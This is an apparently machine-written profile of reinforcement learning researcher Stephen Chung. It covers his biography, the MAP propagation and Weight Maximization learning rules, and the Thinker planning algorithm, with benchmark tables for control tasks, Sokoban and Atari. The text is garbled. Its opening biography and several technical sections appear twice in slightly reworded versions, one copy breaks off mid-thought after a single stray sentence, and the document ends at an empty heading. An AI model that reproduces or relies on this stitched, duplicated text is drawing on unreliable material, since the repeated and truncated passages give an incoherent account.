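# Stephen Chung: reinforcement learning research from UMass Amherst to Cambridge and Dualverse AI

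## Who is Stephen Chung, and what did Chung work on before Cambridge?

Stephen Chung researches reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Chung also co-founded Dualverse AI, a start-up that builds environments in which AI agents carry out scientific research. Chung's papers appear under the name Stephen Chung, while the University of Cambridge's scholarship pages use Ming Hay Chung. As of October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) lists both Dualverse AI and Cambridge as Chung's affiliations.

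On the site of Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, Chung lists a bachelor's in quantitative finance from the University of Hong Kong and a master's in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) under Andrew Barto. The Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Richard Sutton the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025). Chung finished the master's in 2021 and went on to a Cambridge PhD in engineering at Sidney Sussex College, as a Harding scholar supervised by David Krueger. The thesis is titled *Learning to Plan with Reinforcement Learning*, though an older Harding profile gives the title as *Learning to Plan in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

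Chung began the PhD after the 2021 master's and no later than 2023, when *Thinker*, written with Anokhin and Krueger, gave Cambridge as Chung's address. Sources conflict on whether Chung finished the PhD before founding Dualverse AI. In the current Harding profile, Chung has the title "Dr" and describes starting the company after completing the PhD. In a mirrored copy of Chung's personal homepage, Chung is still a PhD candidate and dates the founding to 2025. That homepage also lists the Station, the research environment that Chung and Wenyu Du published in November 2025, so Chung probably founded the company first and completed the doctorate some time after that November.

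A few collaborators recur in Chung's later work. Krueger's stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge and now works at the University of Montreal and at Mila, an AI institute there. Krueger moved during Chung's PhD. The 2023 paper lists Krueger at Cambridge, and *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) lists Krueger at Mila. Ivan Anokhin, co-author of the Thinker algorithm, which lets an agent learn how to use a model of its world before acting, is a PhD student at Mila and names Irina Rish as supervisor. Wenyu Du, of Dualverse AI and the University of Hong Kong, is Chung's co-author on language models and on the Station. Thomas Bush, now a doctoral student at Oxford, worked with Chung as a research assistant in Krueger's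 lab.

Scott Niekum, the roboticist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has a UMass address but could not have been Chung's master's supervisor, because Niekum was teaching elsewhere at the time. Niekum completed a PhD under Barto at UMass in 2013 and taught at the University of Texas at Austin from 2015 to 2022, according to UMass Amherst's *Scott Niekum* page. According to UMass Amherst's *CICS Announces the Hiring of Five New Faculty in 2022* (2022), Niekum returned to Amherst in the fall of 2022. Chung had received the master's about a year earlier.

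### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent is a program that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives rewards. In CartPole, a standard practice task, the environment is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent pushes the cart left or right and earns a point for every moment the pole stays up. The rule by which it picks its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. If R_t is the reward at time t and γ is a number between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

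G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

A policy can be pure reflex, but an agent can also plan if it has a world model, a learned network that predicts how the environment will respond to given actions. The agent plans by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible future actions before choosing its next one. Chung gives the example of a tennis player who, in an unfamiliar position, imagines hitting the ball from the left and from the right and picks the better result, whereas someone driving home just follows habit.

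At UMass Amherst, Chung studied how the network that holds the policy learns. Chung then turned to a higher-level problem, planning, for the PhD.

### Why not backpropagation?

In the older Harding profile, Chung calls it "a miracle" that single neurons with simple learning rules can together produce sophisticated intelligence. To find out whether artificial intelligence could borrow the ideas behind this, Chung looked for learning rules that a brain might plausibly use and tried them on artificial networks.

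Backpropagation, the rule that nearly all artificial networks use, is not a good candidate. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the signals from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to compute how much a small change in each weight would change that error. It is efficient and still trains today's large language models.

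In *MAP Propagation Algorithm*, Chung (2020) gives the usual reasons for doubting that brains learn by backpropagation. A synapse changes mostly in response to what happens at its own two ends, perhaps together with a brain-wide signal, but backpropagation requires each unit to receive an error computed elsewhere in the network. The network must also store its forward values until the errors arrive, and it is unclear how a brain could switch all its neurons between forward and backward phases in step. Finally, the errors have to travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones. This last objection has lost some force, since other researchers have found that networks can learn even with random feedback weights.

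Chung started from an older idea, one that Barto had worked on in the 1980s: treat every unit in the network as a small agent of its own. Each unit draws its output at random from a probability distribution that its inputs and weights determine. The network as a whole acts, a reward comes back, and every unit receives the same reward. It then applies REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992:

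new weights = old weights + α · G · ∇ log π(output given input)

Here α is a small step size, G is the return, and the last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the output just produced more likely. A large positive return makes the unit much more likely to repeat that output for the same input, and a negative return makes it less likely to. Williams proved that these changes, on average, follow the gradient of the return for the whole network, so the units improve the policy together without exchanging error signals. Such a network is called a team of agents, or a coagent network.

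Learning that works only "on average" is slow. The networks in Chung's experiments had 96 hidden units, which sit between input and output. All 96 act at random at the same time, and they share a single score. A unit that did something unhelpful therefore gets credit whenever the other 95 happen to do well, and these errors cancel out only over a great many trials.

Adding units makes this worse. In *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung (2020) varied the size of the network on a one-step logic puzzle. REINFORCE did best at a quarter of the standard size, with 16 units in one hidden layer and 8 in the next, while backpropagation kept improving as the network grew. This is a serious obstacle to training large networks with REINFORCE.

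### MAP propagation

Chung's main remedy appeared in a sole-author paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Chung, 2021). MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the statistical term for the most probable value given the evidence.

The network receives a state, such as the position of the cart and the angle of the pole. Each hidden layer samples its values in turn, and the output layer picks an action. To learn from that action, the algorithm holds the state and the action fixed and adjusts the hidden values. It shifts each hidden unit's value slightly in the direction that makes it more probable given the layer below, and also makes the values in the layer above more probable. All hidden layers can do this at the same time, and Chung repeated it 20 times per action. The hidden values move towards those that would most probably have led from this state to this action. The network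 then applies REINFORCE, using the shifted values in place of the sampled ones.

MAP propagation is meant to reduce the part of REINFORCE's noise that comes from random draws in the hidden layers that had little bearing on the action. Averaging the weight update over all the hidden values that might have accompanied the given state and action would remove this part exactly. Chung proves that the averaging lowers the variance without changing the expected update. The average is generally intractable to compute, so MAP propagation uses the single most probable set of hidden values instead. This introduces some bias, so the updates no longer follow the gradient exactly, even on average. With zero shifting steps, the method is the same as REINFORCE.

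Theorem 2 of the paper connects all this to backpropagation. Suppose that every hidden unit draws its value from a normal distribution, with a mean g that depends on its inputs and a fixed spread σ. Let the hidden values move until they come to rest, at a point where their probability has zero slope. The theorem states that the REINFORCE update for every weight is then equal to the update that backpropagation would give at those same values. (Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw, so the comparison relies on a standard device, the reparametrization trick, which rewrites each draw as a fixed function of the inputs and some separately drawn noise.)

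The proof makes the reason fairly easy to see. In the last hidden layer, the resting value h of a unit satisfies

h = g + σ² · ∂ log π(action) / ∂h

The difference between h and its mean g is thus, apart from the factor σ², the error signal that backpropagation would have sent down from the output. Each lower layer gets its difference from the layer above in a similar way. For a normally distributed unit, REINFORCE changes the weights in proportion to this difference. So a local rule matches backpropagation because the error has already passed down through the network as the hidden values settled.

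This result applies to the resting point, though. Twenty steps bring the values closer to that point but aren't guaranteed to reach it, and the matching backpropagation update is computed at the shifted values rather than the values the network had when it acted.

### How well did it learn?

Chung tested the method on four standard control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot (swing up a two-jointed arm), LunarLander (land a spacecraft) and MountainCar (get an underpowered car up a hill). Each network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The comparison included plain REINFORCE, REINFORCE with a noise-reduction method that Philip Thomas proposed in 2011, and a conventional network of similar shape whose hidden units learned by backpropagation. The figures are average returns over all training episodes, with the standard deviation over ten runs in brackets. Higher returns are better, so negative returns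 are better the closer they are to zero.

| Task | MAP propagation | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with Thomas's method | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −100.29 (5.40) | −148.42 (47.65) | −149.11 (33.50) | −106.29 (15.00) |
| CartPole | 459.70 (13.89) | 47.29 (8.22) | 112.58 (42.54) | 458.96 (9.44) |
| LunarLander | 127.88 (24.57) | −62.05 (16.16) | −54.61 (23.47) | 104.92 (31.98) |
| MountainCar | 39.45 (30.48) | −35.52 (0.65) | −4.65 (0.21) | 4.30 (59.28) |

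MAP propagation beat both forms of REINFORCE by a wide margin on every task. All the systems used a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return. The REINFORCE teams had an advantage because their critic learned by backpropagation, while MAP propagation trained its own.

MAP propagation led backpropagation in all four rows, but with ten runs each, none of the gaps reaches two standard errors. The fair reading is that it learns about as fast, which is roughly what Chung claims. It came out slightly behind on two simpler tests. One was a puzzle in which 5 bits of the input point to one of 32 others, and the other was a regression task, where its final accuracy was a little lower.

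I would not lean too hard on the tenfold gap over REINFORCE on CartPole, either.

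## Who is Stephen Chung, and what did Chung work on before Cambridge?

Stephen Chung researches reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Chung also co-founded Dualverse AI, a start-up that builds environments in which AI agents carry out scientific research. Chung's papers appear under the name Stephen Chung, while the University of Cambridge's scholarship pages use Ming Hay Chung. As of October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) lists both Dualverse AI and Cambridge as Chung's affiliations.

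On the site of Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, Chung lists a bachelor's in quantitative finance from the University of Hong Kong and then a master's in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) under Andrew Barto. The Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Richard Sutton the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025). Chung finished the master's in 2021 and went on to a PhD in engineering at Sidney Sussex College, Cambridge, as a Harding scholar supervised by David Krueger. The thesis is titled *Learning to Plan with Reinforcement Learning*, though it appears as *Learning to Plan in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* in an older Harding profile of Chung.

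Chung began the PhD after the 2021 master's and no later than 2023, when *Thinker*, by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, gave Cambridge as Chung's address. The end date is less clear. In the current Harding profile, Chung has the title "Dr" and describes starting Dualverse AI after completing the PhD. But a mirrored copy of Chung's personal homepage lists Chung as a PhD candidate and dates the company's founding to 2025. That homepage already includes the Station, the research environment that Chung and Wenyu Du published in November 2025, so Chung probably founded the company first and finished the doctorate some time after that November.

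A few collaborators recur in the later work. Krueger's stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge and now works at the University of Montreal and at Mila, a Montreal AI institute. Krueger moved during Chung's PhD. The 2023 paper lists Krueger at Cambridge, and *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) lists Krueger at Mila. Ivan Anokhin, co-author of the Thinker algorithm (by which an agent learns how to use a model of its world before acting), is a PhD student at Mila and names Irina Rish as supervisor. Wenyu Du, of Dualverse AI and the University of Hong Kong, is Chung's co-author on language models and on the Station. Thomas Bush, now a doctoral student at Oxford, worked with Chung as a research assistant in Krueger's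 lab.

Scott Niekum, the roboticist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has a UMass address but could not have been Chung's master's supervisor, because Chung already had the degree when Niekum returned to Amherst in the fall of 2022, a date given in UMass Amherst's *CICS Announces the Hiring of Five New Faculty in 2022* (2022). Niekum completed a PhD under Barto at UMass in 2013 and taught at the University of Texas at Austin from 2015 to 2022, according to UMass Amherst's *Scott Niekum* page.

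### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent is a program that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives rewards. In CartPole, a standard practice task, the environment is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent pushes the cart left or right and earns a point for every moment the pole stays up. The rule by which it picks its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. If R_t is the reward at time t and γ is a number between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

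G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

A policy can be pure reflex, but an agent may also have a world model, a learned network that predicts how the environment will respond to given actions. The agent can use this model to plan, choosing its next action by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible future actions. Chung gives the example of a tennis player in an unfamiliar position, who imagines hitting the ball from the left and from the right and picks the better result, whereas someone driving home just follows habit.

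At UMass, Chung studied how the network that represents the policy learns. This is a lower-level problem than planning, which became the subject of Chung's PhD.

### Why not backpropagation?

In the older Harding profile, Chung calls it "a miracle" that neurons with simple learning rules can together produce sophisticated intelligence. To find out whether artificial intelligence could borrow the ideas behind this, Chung looked for learning rules that a brain might plausibly use and tried them on artificial networks.

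Backpropagation, the learning rule that nearly all artificial networks use, is not a good candidate. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to compute how much a small change in each weight would change that error. It is efficient and still trains today's large language models.

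Chung (2020), in *MAP Propagation Algorithm*, gives the usual reasons for doubting that brains learn by backpropagation. A synapse changes mostly in response to activity in the two neurons it connects, perhaps together with some global signal, but backpropagation requires each unit to receive an error computed elsewhere in the network. The network must also store its forward values until the errors arrive, and it is unclear how a brain could switch all its neurons between a forward and a backward phase at the same time. Finally, the errors have to travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones. This last objection is somewhat weaker now, since other researchers have found that networks can learn even with random feedback weights.

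Chung started from an older idea, one that Barto had worked on in the 1980s: treat every unit in the network as a small agent of its own. Each unit draws its output at random from a probability distribution that its inputs and weights determine. The network as a whole acts, a reward comes back, and every unit receives the same reward. It then applies REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992:

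new weights = old weights + α · G · ∇ log π(output given input)

Here α is a small step size, G is the return, and the last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the unit's latest output more likely. A large positive return therefore makes the unit much more likely to repeat that output for the same input, and a negative return makes it less likely. Williams proved that, on average, these changes follow the gradient of the return for the whole network, so the units improve the policy together without exchanging error signals. Such a network is called a team of agents, or a coagent network.

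The problem is that this is true only on average. The networks in Chung's experiments had 96 hidden units (units between input and output), which all try things at random at the same time and all receive the same score. A unit that did something unhelpful still gets credit when the other 95 happen to do well, and it takes many trials for these errors to cancel out.

Adding units makes this worse, which nearly rules out REINFORCE for training large networks. In *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung (2020) varied the size of the network on a one-step logic puzzle. REINFORCE did best at a quarter of the standard size, with 16 units in one hidden layer and 8 in the next, while backpropagation kept improving as the network grew.

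### MAP propagation

Chung's main remedy appeared in a sole-author paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Chung, 2021). MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the statistical term for the most probable value given the evidence.

The network receives a state, such as the position of the cart and the angle of the pole. Each hidden layer samples its values in turn, and the output layer picks an action. Before learning from that action, the algorithm holds the state and action fixed and adjusts the hidden values. It shifts each hidden unit's value slightly in the direction that most increases the probability of that value given the layer below, and of the values in the layer above given that unit. All hidden layers can do this at the same time, and Chung repeated it 20 times per action. The hidden values move towards the ones that would most probably have led from this state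 to this action. The network then applies REINFORCE, using the shifted values in place of the sampled ones.

MAP propagation is meant to reduce the noise in REINFORCE, part of which comes from random draws in the hidden layers that had little bearing on the action. Averaging the weight update over all the hidden values that could have accompanied the given state and action would remove that part exactly. Chung proves that this averaging lowers the variance without changing the expected update. The average is generally intractable to compute, so MAP propagation uses the single most probable set of hidden values instead. This introduces some bias, so the updates no longer follow the gradient exactly, even on average. With zero shifting steps, the method reduces to REINFORCE.

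Theorem 2 of the paper connects all this to backpropagation. Suppose that every hidden unit draws its value from a normal distribution, with a mean g that depends on its inputs and a fixed spread σ. Let the hidden values move until they come to rest, at a point where their probability has zero slope. The theorem states that the REINFORCE update for every weight is then equal to the update that backpropagation would give at those same values. (Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw, so the comparison relies on a standard device, the reparametrization trick, which rewrites each draw as a fixed function of the inputs and some separately drawn noise.)

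The proof makes the reason fairly easy to see. In the last hidden layer, the resting value h of a unit satisfies

h = g + σ² · ∂ log π(action) / ∂h

The difference between h and its mean g is thus, apart from the factor σ², the error signal that backpropagation would have sent down from the output. Each lower layer is displaced by the layer above it in a similar way. For a normally distributed unit, REINFORCE changes the weights in proportion to this difference. So a local rule gives the same result as backpropagation, because the error has already moved down through the network as the hidden values settled.

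However, this result applies at the resting point. Twenty steps bring the values closer to that point but are not guaranteed to reach it. The matching backpropagation update is also the one at the shifted values, not at the values the network had when it acted.

### How well did it learn?

Chung tested the method on four standard control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot (swing up a two-jointed arm), LunarLander (land a spacecraft) and MountainCar (get an underpowered car up a hill). Each network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The comparison included plain REINFORCE, REINFORCE with a noise-reduction method that Philip Thomas proposed in 2011, and a conventional network of similar shape whose hidden units learned by backpropagation. The figures are average returns over all training episodes, with the standard deviation over ten runs in brackets. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

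| Task | MAP propagation | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with Thomas's method | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −100.29 (5.40) | −148.42 (47.65) | −149.11 (33.50) | −106.29 (15.00) |
| CartPole | 459.70 (13.89) | 47.29 (8.22) | 112.58 (42.54) | 458.96 (9.44) |
| LunarLander | 127.88 (24.57) | −62.05 (16.16) | −54.61 (23.47) | 104.92 (31.98) |
| MountainCar | 39.45 (30.48) | −35.52 (0.65) | −4.65 (0.21) | 4.30 (59.28) |

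MAP propagation beats both forms of REINFORCE by a wide margin on every task. All the systems used a critic, a second network that estimates how much return to expect. The REINFORCE teams had some help because their critic learned by backpropagation, while MAP propagation trained its own.

MAP propagation was ahead of backpropagation in all four rows, but with ten runs each, none of the gaps reaches two standard errors. A fair reading is that it learned about as fast, which is roughly what Chung claims. It did slightly worse than backpropagation on two simpler tests. One was a puzzle in which 5 bits of the input point to one of 32 others, and the other was a regression task, where its final accuracy was a little lower.

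The tenfold gap over REINFORCE on CartPole also needs some care, because REINFORCE's performance evidently depends a good deal on the set-up. In the *Learning by Competition* experiments, where the hidden units could only output 0 or 1, plain REINFORCE averaged 163.92 on the same task, and 363.71 with Thomas's method.

The most curious result came from MountainCar, where the car has to roll backwards first to gain momentum. An agent that never discovers this can easily end up doing nothing useful. In most runs the backpropagation agents got stuck in the early episodes, even with an added incentive to act randomly, while the MAP propagation teams reached the goal in every run. Chung tentatively suggests that a random choice by a unit in a lower layer amounts to trying a more abstract action, whereas an ordinary agent only tries single pushes. This may be right, but the evidence comes mostly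 from one task.

With 20 shifting steps, MAP propagation needs 20 times as many layer updates as backpropagation. Its layers can update in parallel, which backpropagation does not allow, but the time this saves is limited because the output's influence moves down only one layer per step, and a deeper network would presumably need more steps. The method removes two biologically implausible features of backpropagation, the distant error signal and the strict alternation of phases, but its feedback connections must still mirror the forward ones. Chung also describes its restriction to reinforcement learning tasks as a major limitation. The experiments used tiny networks on tasks that other algorithms already solved more efficiently, so they leave open whether the results would hold in a large network.

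### Weight Maximization

*Learning by Competition*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, addresses the same noise by keeping REINFORCE and changing the reward. Only the output unit is still rewarded with the return from the environment. Each hidden unit is instead rewarded for increasing the size of its outgoing weights, through which it influences the units above. If v stands for those weights and Δv for their latest change, the reward is v · Δv. The units above should learn large weights for a signal that helps them and weights near zero for one that is only noise, so the size of a unit's outgoing weights roughly measures its usefulness. Chung calls the method Weight Maximization and proves that a unit maximizing this reward approximately follows the gradient of the return from the environment. The error grows with the square of the size of the outgoing weights, so the more successful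 a unit is, the further it can stray from that gradient. A mild penalty on large weights reduces the problem and also makes the units compete for a limited amount of weight.

Over ten runs with units that output 0 or 1, Weight Maximization averaged 390.38 on CartPole, against 163.92 for REINFORCE and 411.82 for a conventional network trained with backpropagation. On LunarLander it beat both, averaging 111.23 against −94.23 for REINFORCE and 71.77 for backpropagation. It requires the same amount of computation as backpropagation. Its weakness is biological plausibility. Synapses change much more slowly than neurons fire, so Chung built a second version in which the weight changes act as a slow and delayed signal, but it averaged only 39.04 on LunarLander. It is also unknown whether a neuron has any molecular means of using changes in its outgoing synapses to adjust its incoming ones.

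A follow-up, *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (2023), came out while Chung was at Cambridge. Chung's planning research there did not depend on replacing backpropagation. In the 2024 paper with Niekum and Krueger, the networks that predict an agent's actions learn by ordinary gradient descent.

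## How does the Thinker algorithm let an agent learn to plan?

In the best-known planning programs, people wrote the search procedure by hand. AlphaGo, which beat the world's top Go players, and its successor MuZero, which learned its own world model, both used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures from the present position. Each simulation starts at the root and chooses a branch at every fork using a formula that favours branches that have given good results or have rarely been tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program records an estimate of how good it is, then returns to the root. After many simulations, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. Neural networks learn to supply the estimates, but the formula, the rule for returning to the root and the rule for choosing the final move stay fixed.

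Chung wanted the agent to learn these rules too. This is hard because the agent must learn to find promising plans, judge them, compare them and carry out the best one, all at once. If the agent is also still learning its world model, the predictions it practises on may be wrong. The Thinker algorithm, which Chung and colleagues published in 2023, recasts planning as a task that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Anokhin completed the main research for the paper while still at Cambridge.

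Thinker draws on an idea from neuroscience. György Buzsáki and others have proposed that the brain plans through "internalized actions", in which the machinery that normally sends actions to the body sends them to an internal model of the world instead. Consistent with this, the brain regions behind habits and those behind deliberate choices have a similar structure. In Thinker, one agent likewise chooses both real and imaginary actions and learns both in the same way. The only difference is that real actions go to the environment and imaginary ones go to a model of it.

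### One stage, step by step

Thinker changes the environment but not the learning method. Before each real step, it adds K − 1 imaginary steps, in which the agent's actions go to the world model. The imaginary steps and the real step together form a stage of K steps. In the main experiments K was 20, so each real step followed 19 imaginary ones.

In each imaginary step, the agent chooses an action to try in the model and whether to reset, which means returning to the real present position afterwards. Without a reset, the next imaginary action continues from the predicted position, so the steps between two resets make up a rollout. Thinker forces a reset after five steps because a learned model may be inaccurate further ahead. An agent that always searches to full depth completes three rollouts of five steps and one of four. An agent can also abandon a bad rollout after one step, or repeat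 a good one and try different actions near its end. The twentieth action is taken in the real environment, and a new stage begins.

Learning from 19 predicted screens at once would be difficult, so the agent receives a short summary called the tree representation. It describes only the root and the position the agent has just reached. For each of these, it gives the predicted reward, the estimated value (the return to expect from there on) and the action probabilities of a "base policy", which the world model is trained to match to the agent's real choices. For each possible next action, it also gives how often the agent has tried it and the mean and highest returns of the rollouts that passed through it. The summary typically contains fewer than 100 numbers. In the main experiments, the agent also received the world model's hidden state, its internal description of the position just reached.

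Imaginary steps earn no reward, while the real step earns the environment's usual reward. An imaginary action therefore helps the agent only if it leads to better real actions, and the agent gains nothing from a plan that looks excellent because the model is wrong. Thinker also spreads the discount over the stage, so that 20 steps discount future rewards as much as one real step normally would. Chung and colleagues also tried a separate reward for finding better rollouts, but it only slightly sped up early learning.

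Any reinforcement learning method can run on this modified environment. The experiments used IMPALA, a standard method in which one output of a network chooses actions and another estimates the return. Drawing on Thinker, Chung and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on language models that researchers put most of their effort into algorithms and could gain a good deal by redesigning the environment.

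### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. An agent can go left or right, the discount γ is 0.9, and K is 5, which allows four imaginary steps. The agent tries left twice, resets, and tries right twice. The return of a rollout of n steps is

g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ + γⁿ⁺¹vₙ

where r₀ is the reward at the root, which Thinker sets to 0, r₁ to rₙ are the predicted rewards, and vₙ is the estimated value of the last position. This value stands in for everything that would happen after the rollout stops.

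Suppose that going left twice brings rewards of 0 and 1 and ends in a position worth 5, while going right twice brings 1 and 0 and ends in a position worth 2. Then:

- left: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 5 = 4.455
- right: 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 2 = 2.358

Left looks much better, although right gives a reward sooner. A shorter search could have favored right. If the estimated values after one step are 4 on the left and 3 on the right, the one-step returns are 3.24 and 3.33.

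The agent doesn't have to go left. Its network takes the returns as inputs, along with the rest of the summary, and training determines how much weight they get. If the model tends to overestimate the value of positions like the one on the left, the agent can learn to go right anyway.

### The world model and its pictures

The world model is a "dual network" made up of two recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. The state-reward network takes the current screen and a sequence of actions, and predicts the screens and rewards that follow, as well as whether the game ends. The value-policy network takes the same inputs plus the predicted screens, and predicts the values and the base policy. The two networks learn separately from a stored record of real play. If the predicted screens are poor, the value-policy network can learn to ignore them.

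Thinker's state-reward network has a decoder that turns its internal state into an image of the predicted screen, whereas MuZero's model does not predict screens. In Breakout, a game about bouncing a ball off a paddle, training the decoder by comparing predicted and real screens pixel by pixel gave sharp images without the ball, which covers too few pixels to affect the error much. Chung and colleagues therefore ran both screens through the early layers of the value-policy network and compared the outputs. Those layers pick out what matters for choosing actions, and the ball appeared early in training. The images were recognisable even though this training never compared pixels, probably because the layers are convolutional and preserve local detail.

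In Sokoban, this way of comparing screens helped only slightly. Predicting screens at all and splitting the model into two networks both made a large difference.

### Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares, four of each in these experiments. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agents trained on 900,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels solved after 20 and 50 million frames of real play, with Thinker's results averaged over five random seeds.

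| System | How it plans | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | Learned search in a learned model | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, original result | Inside its network, with no explicit model | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, rerun by Chung and colleagues | As above | 68% | 92% |
| IMPALA with a larger network | No planning procedure | 14% | 45% |
| I2A | One rollout for each possible first action | 21% | 43% |
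| Dreamer-v3 | Trains its policy on imagined experience | 12% | 32% |
| MuZero | MCTS in a learned model | 0% | 21% |
| VIN | Network built to imitate a planning algorithm | 12% | 21% |
| ATreeC | Tries every action sequence to a fixed depth | 1% | 3% |

An agent trained on ordinary Sokoban with the same learning algorithm and a similar network solved 56.7% of levels, compared with 94.5% with Thinker, so the modified environment made a large difference.

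Thinker's lead over DRC is much less impressive, shrinking from 8 points at 20 million frames to 2 at 50 million. Earlier work usually trained for at least 500 million frames, at least ten times as many as Thinker's runs, so the result is mainly about learning from limited experience. Thinker also took about seven days to train on two A100 graphics processors, compared with two days for DRC and one for the plain agent, so someone short of computing time could reasonably prefer DRC. Thinker was not unusually slow for a system with an explicit world model, since Dreamer-v3 took about eight days and MuZero ten.

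### Does the planning do the work?

Two results indicate that the agent uses its rollouts. When Chung and colleagues replaced the imaginary actions with random ones, performance fell sharply. The base policy, which acts without planning, also solved clearly fewer levels than the full agent, even at the end of training.

The agent doesn't need many imaginary steps. Training with K = 10 worked as well as K = 20, and K = 2 already beat the agent without Thinker. With K = 1, which leaves no imaginary steps, the agent did worse than on ordinary Sokoban, probably because the network relied too heavily on the value estimates in its summary and neglected the position. Randomly hiding the summary a fifth of the time removed the problem.

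Other tests examined the "hints" in the summary, which are the visit counts and the mean and highest returns. Without hints, the agent learned more slowly and finished slightly lower. With hints but no recurrent memory, it did about as well as the full agent, and training took three days instead of seven. Without either, it failed to learn to plan because it had no record of its earlier rollouts when it had to act. It also failed without the base policy and its value estimates, even with memory. So the agent learns to plan, but with a good deal of help. People chose the summary statistics, inspired by MCTS, although an agent with memory can largely do without them.

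The agents learned to search differently from MCTS. They tended to follow one plan deep into the future and reset when it went badly, such as when a box got stuck. Their real actions reflected both visit counts and returns, and matched the highest rollout return most closely.

Given the same trained model, MCTS needed 1,280 simulations to solve as many levels as the agent did with K = 20, a roughly sixtyfold difference. This probably overstates the advantage of the learned search, because the agent also received the model's hidden state and could choose good moves partly from that. A stricter experiment used the true rules of Sokoban as the model and a fixed, poor base policy, and gave the agent only the tree representation. With K = 10 the agent performed about as well as MCTS with 60 simulations, which is about a sixfold advantage. With K = 40 it beat an exhaustive search five moves deep,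 which takes 3,905 simulations.

### Atari

Chung and colleagues also trained agents on 57 Atari games, for 200 million frames each. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human level, the median score was 261% with Thinker and 102% without it. Rainbow, a strong older method with no world model, had a median of 223%. Thinker's score was well short of the best result available, as another method, LASER, had reached 431%. Chung and colleagues had not tuned Thinker for Atari, and they aimed to show that the same algorithm did better with Thinker than without it.

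The gains varied widely between games. In Chopper Command, a shooting game, the agent scored 843,973 with Thinker and 1,046 without. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 4,206 with Thinker and 7,118 without, perhaps because the character moves so slowly that five steps of lookahead cover little distance. The Thinker agent made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration before any reward arrives. Scores can also vary a lot between training runs. Three runs of Battle Zone ended between 31,110 and 78,740. Most games had only one run, so the median over all the games is more reliable than any single score.

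### Was it the first, and what are its limits?

Chung and colleagues call Thinker the first work to show that a reinforcement learning agent can learn to plan with a learned world model in complex environments. The claim depends on three conditions. The agent must learn how to choose its imaginary actions, which rules out MuZero. It must use a learned model, which rules out DRC and VIN. The environment must also be complex, which rules out the Imagination-based Planner of 2017, whose agent could already choose between imagining and acting. Complexity is a matter of degree. The claim seems fair as worded, but the advance was to combine learned planning with a learned model and make it work on hard tasks.

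Chung and his coauthors name three limits. Thinker needs a lot of computation, because the agent must make K decisions for each real step and a model must also be trained. Its planning is rigid, since every rollout starts from the current state and the number of steps is fixed. The model also predicts a single future for each action, which may work badly in highly random environments. Another limit is that the agent plans in the environment's smallest actions, so it cannot consider a broad plan such as clearing a corridor first.

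### Do the rollouts show all of the agent's planning?

Chung and colleagues list interpretability among Thinker's advantages, because a person can watch the predicted screens and see what the agent is considering. The experiment with random imaginary actions partly supports this, since the rollouts clearly influence what the agent does.

The pictures may not show all of the agent's planning. The agent's recurrent memory includes an attention mechanism that reaches back 40 steps, or two full stages, and is meant to hold plans while the agent carries them out. The agent also processes the model's hidden state in a separate network. Chung and colleagues think it likely that the agents use this hidden state to choose their actions, but did not investigate it. Planning can happen inside a network, as Bush and colleagues showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*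 (2025). They found that DRC agents refine a plan internally when they get extra time before moving.

The version without memory performed about as well, and its rollouts would be easier to trust as an explanation of its decisions. But that version still received the hidden state, so the rollouts may not explain every decision.

### Will learned planning win?

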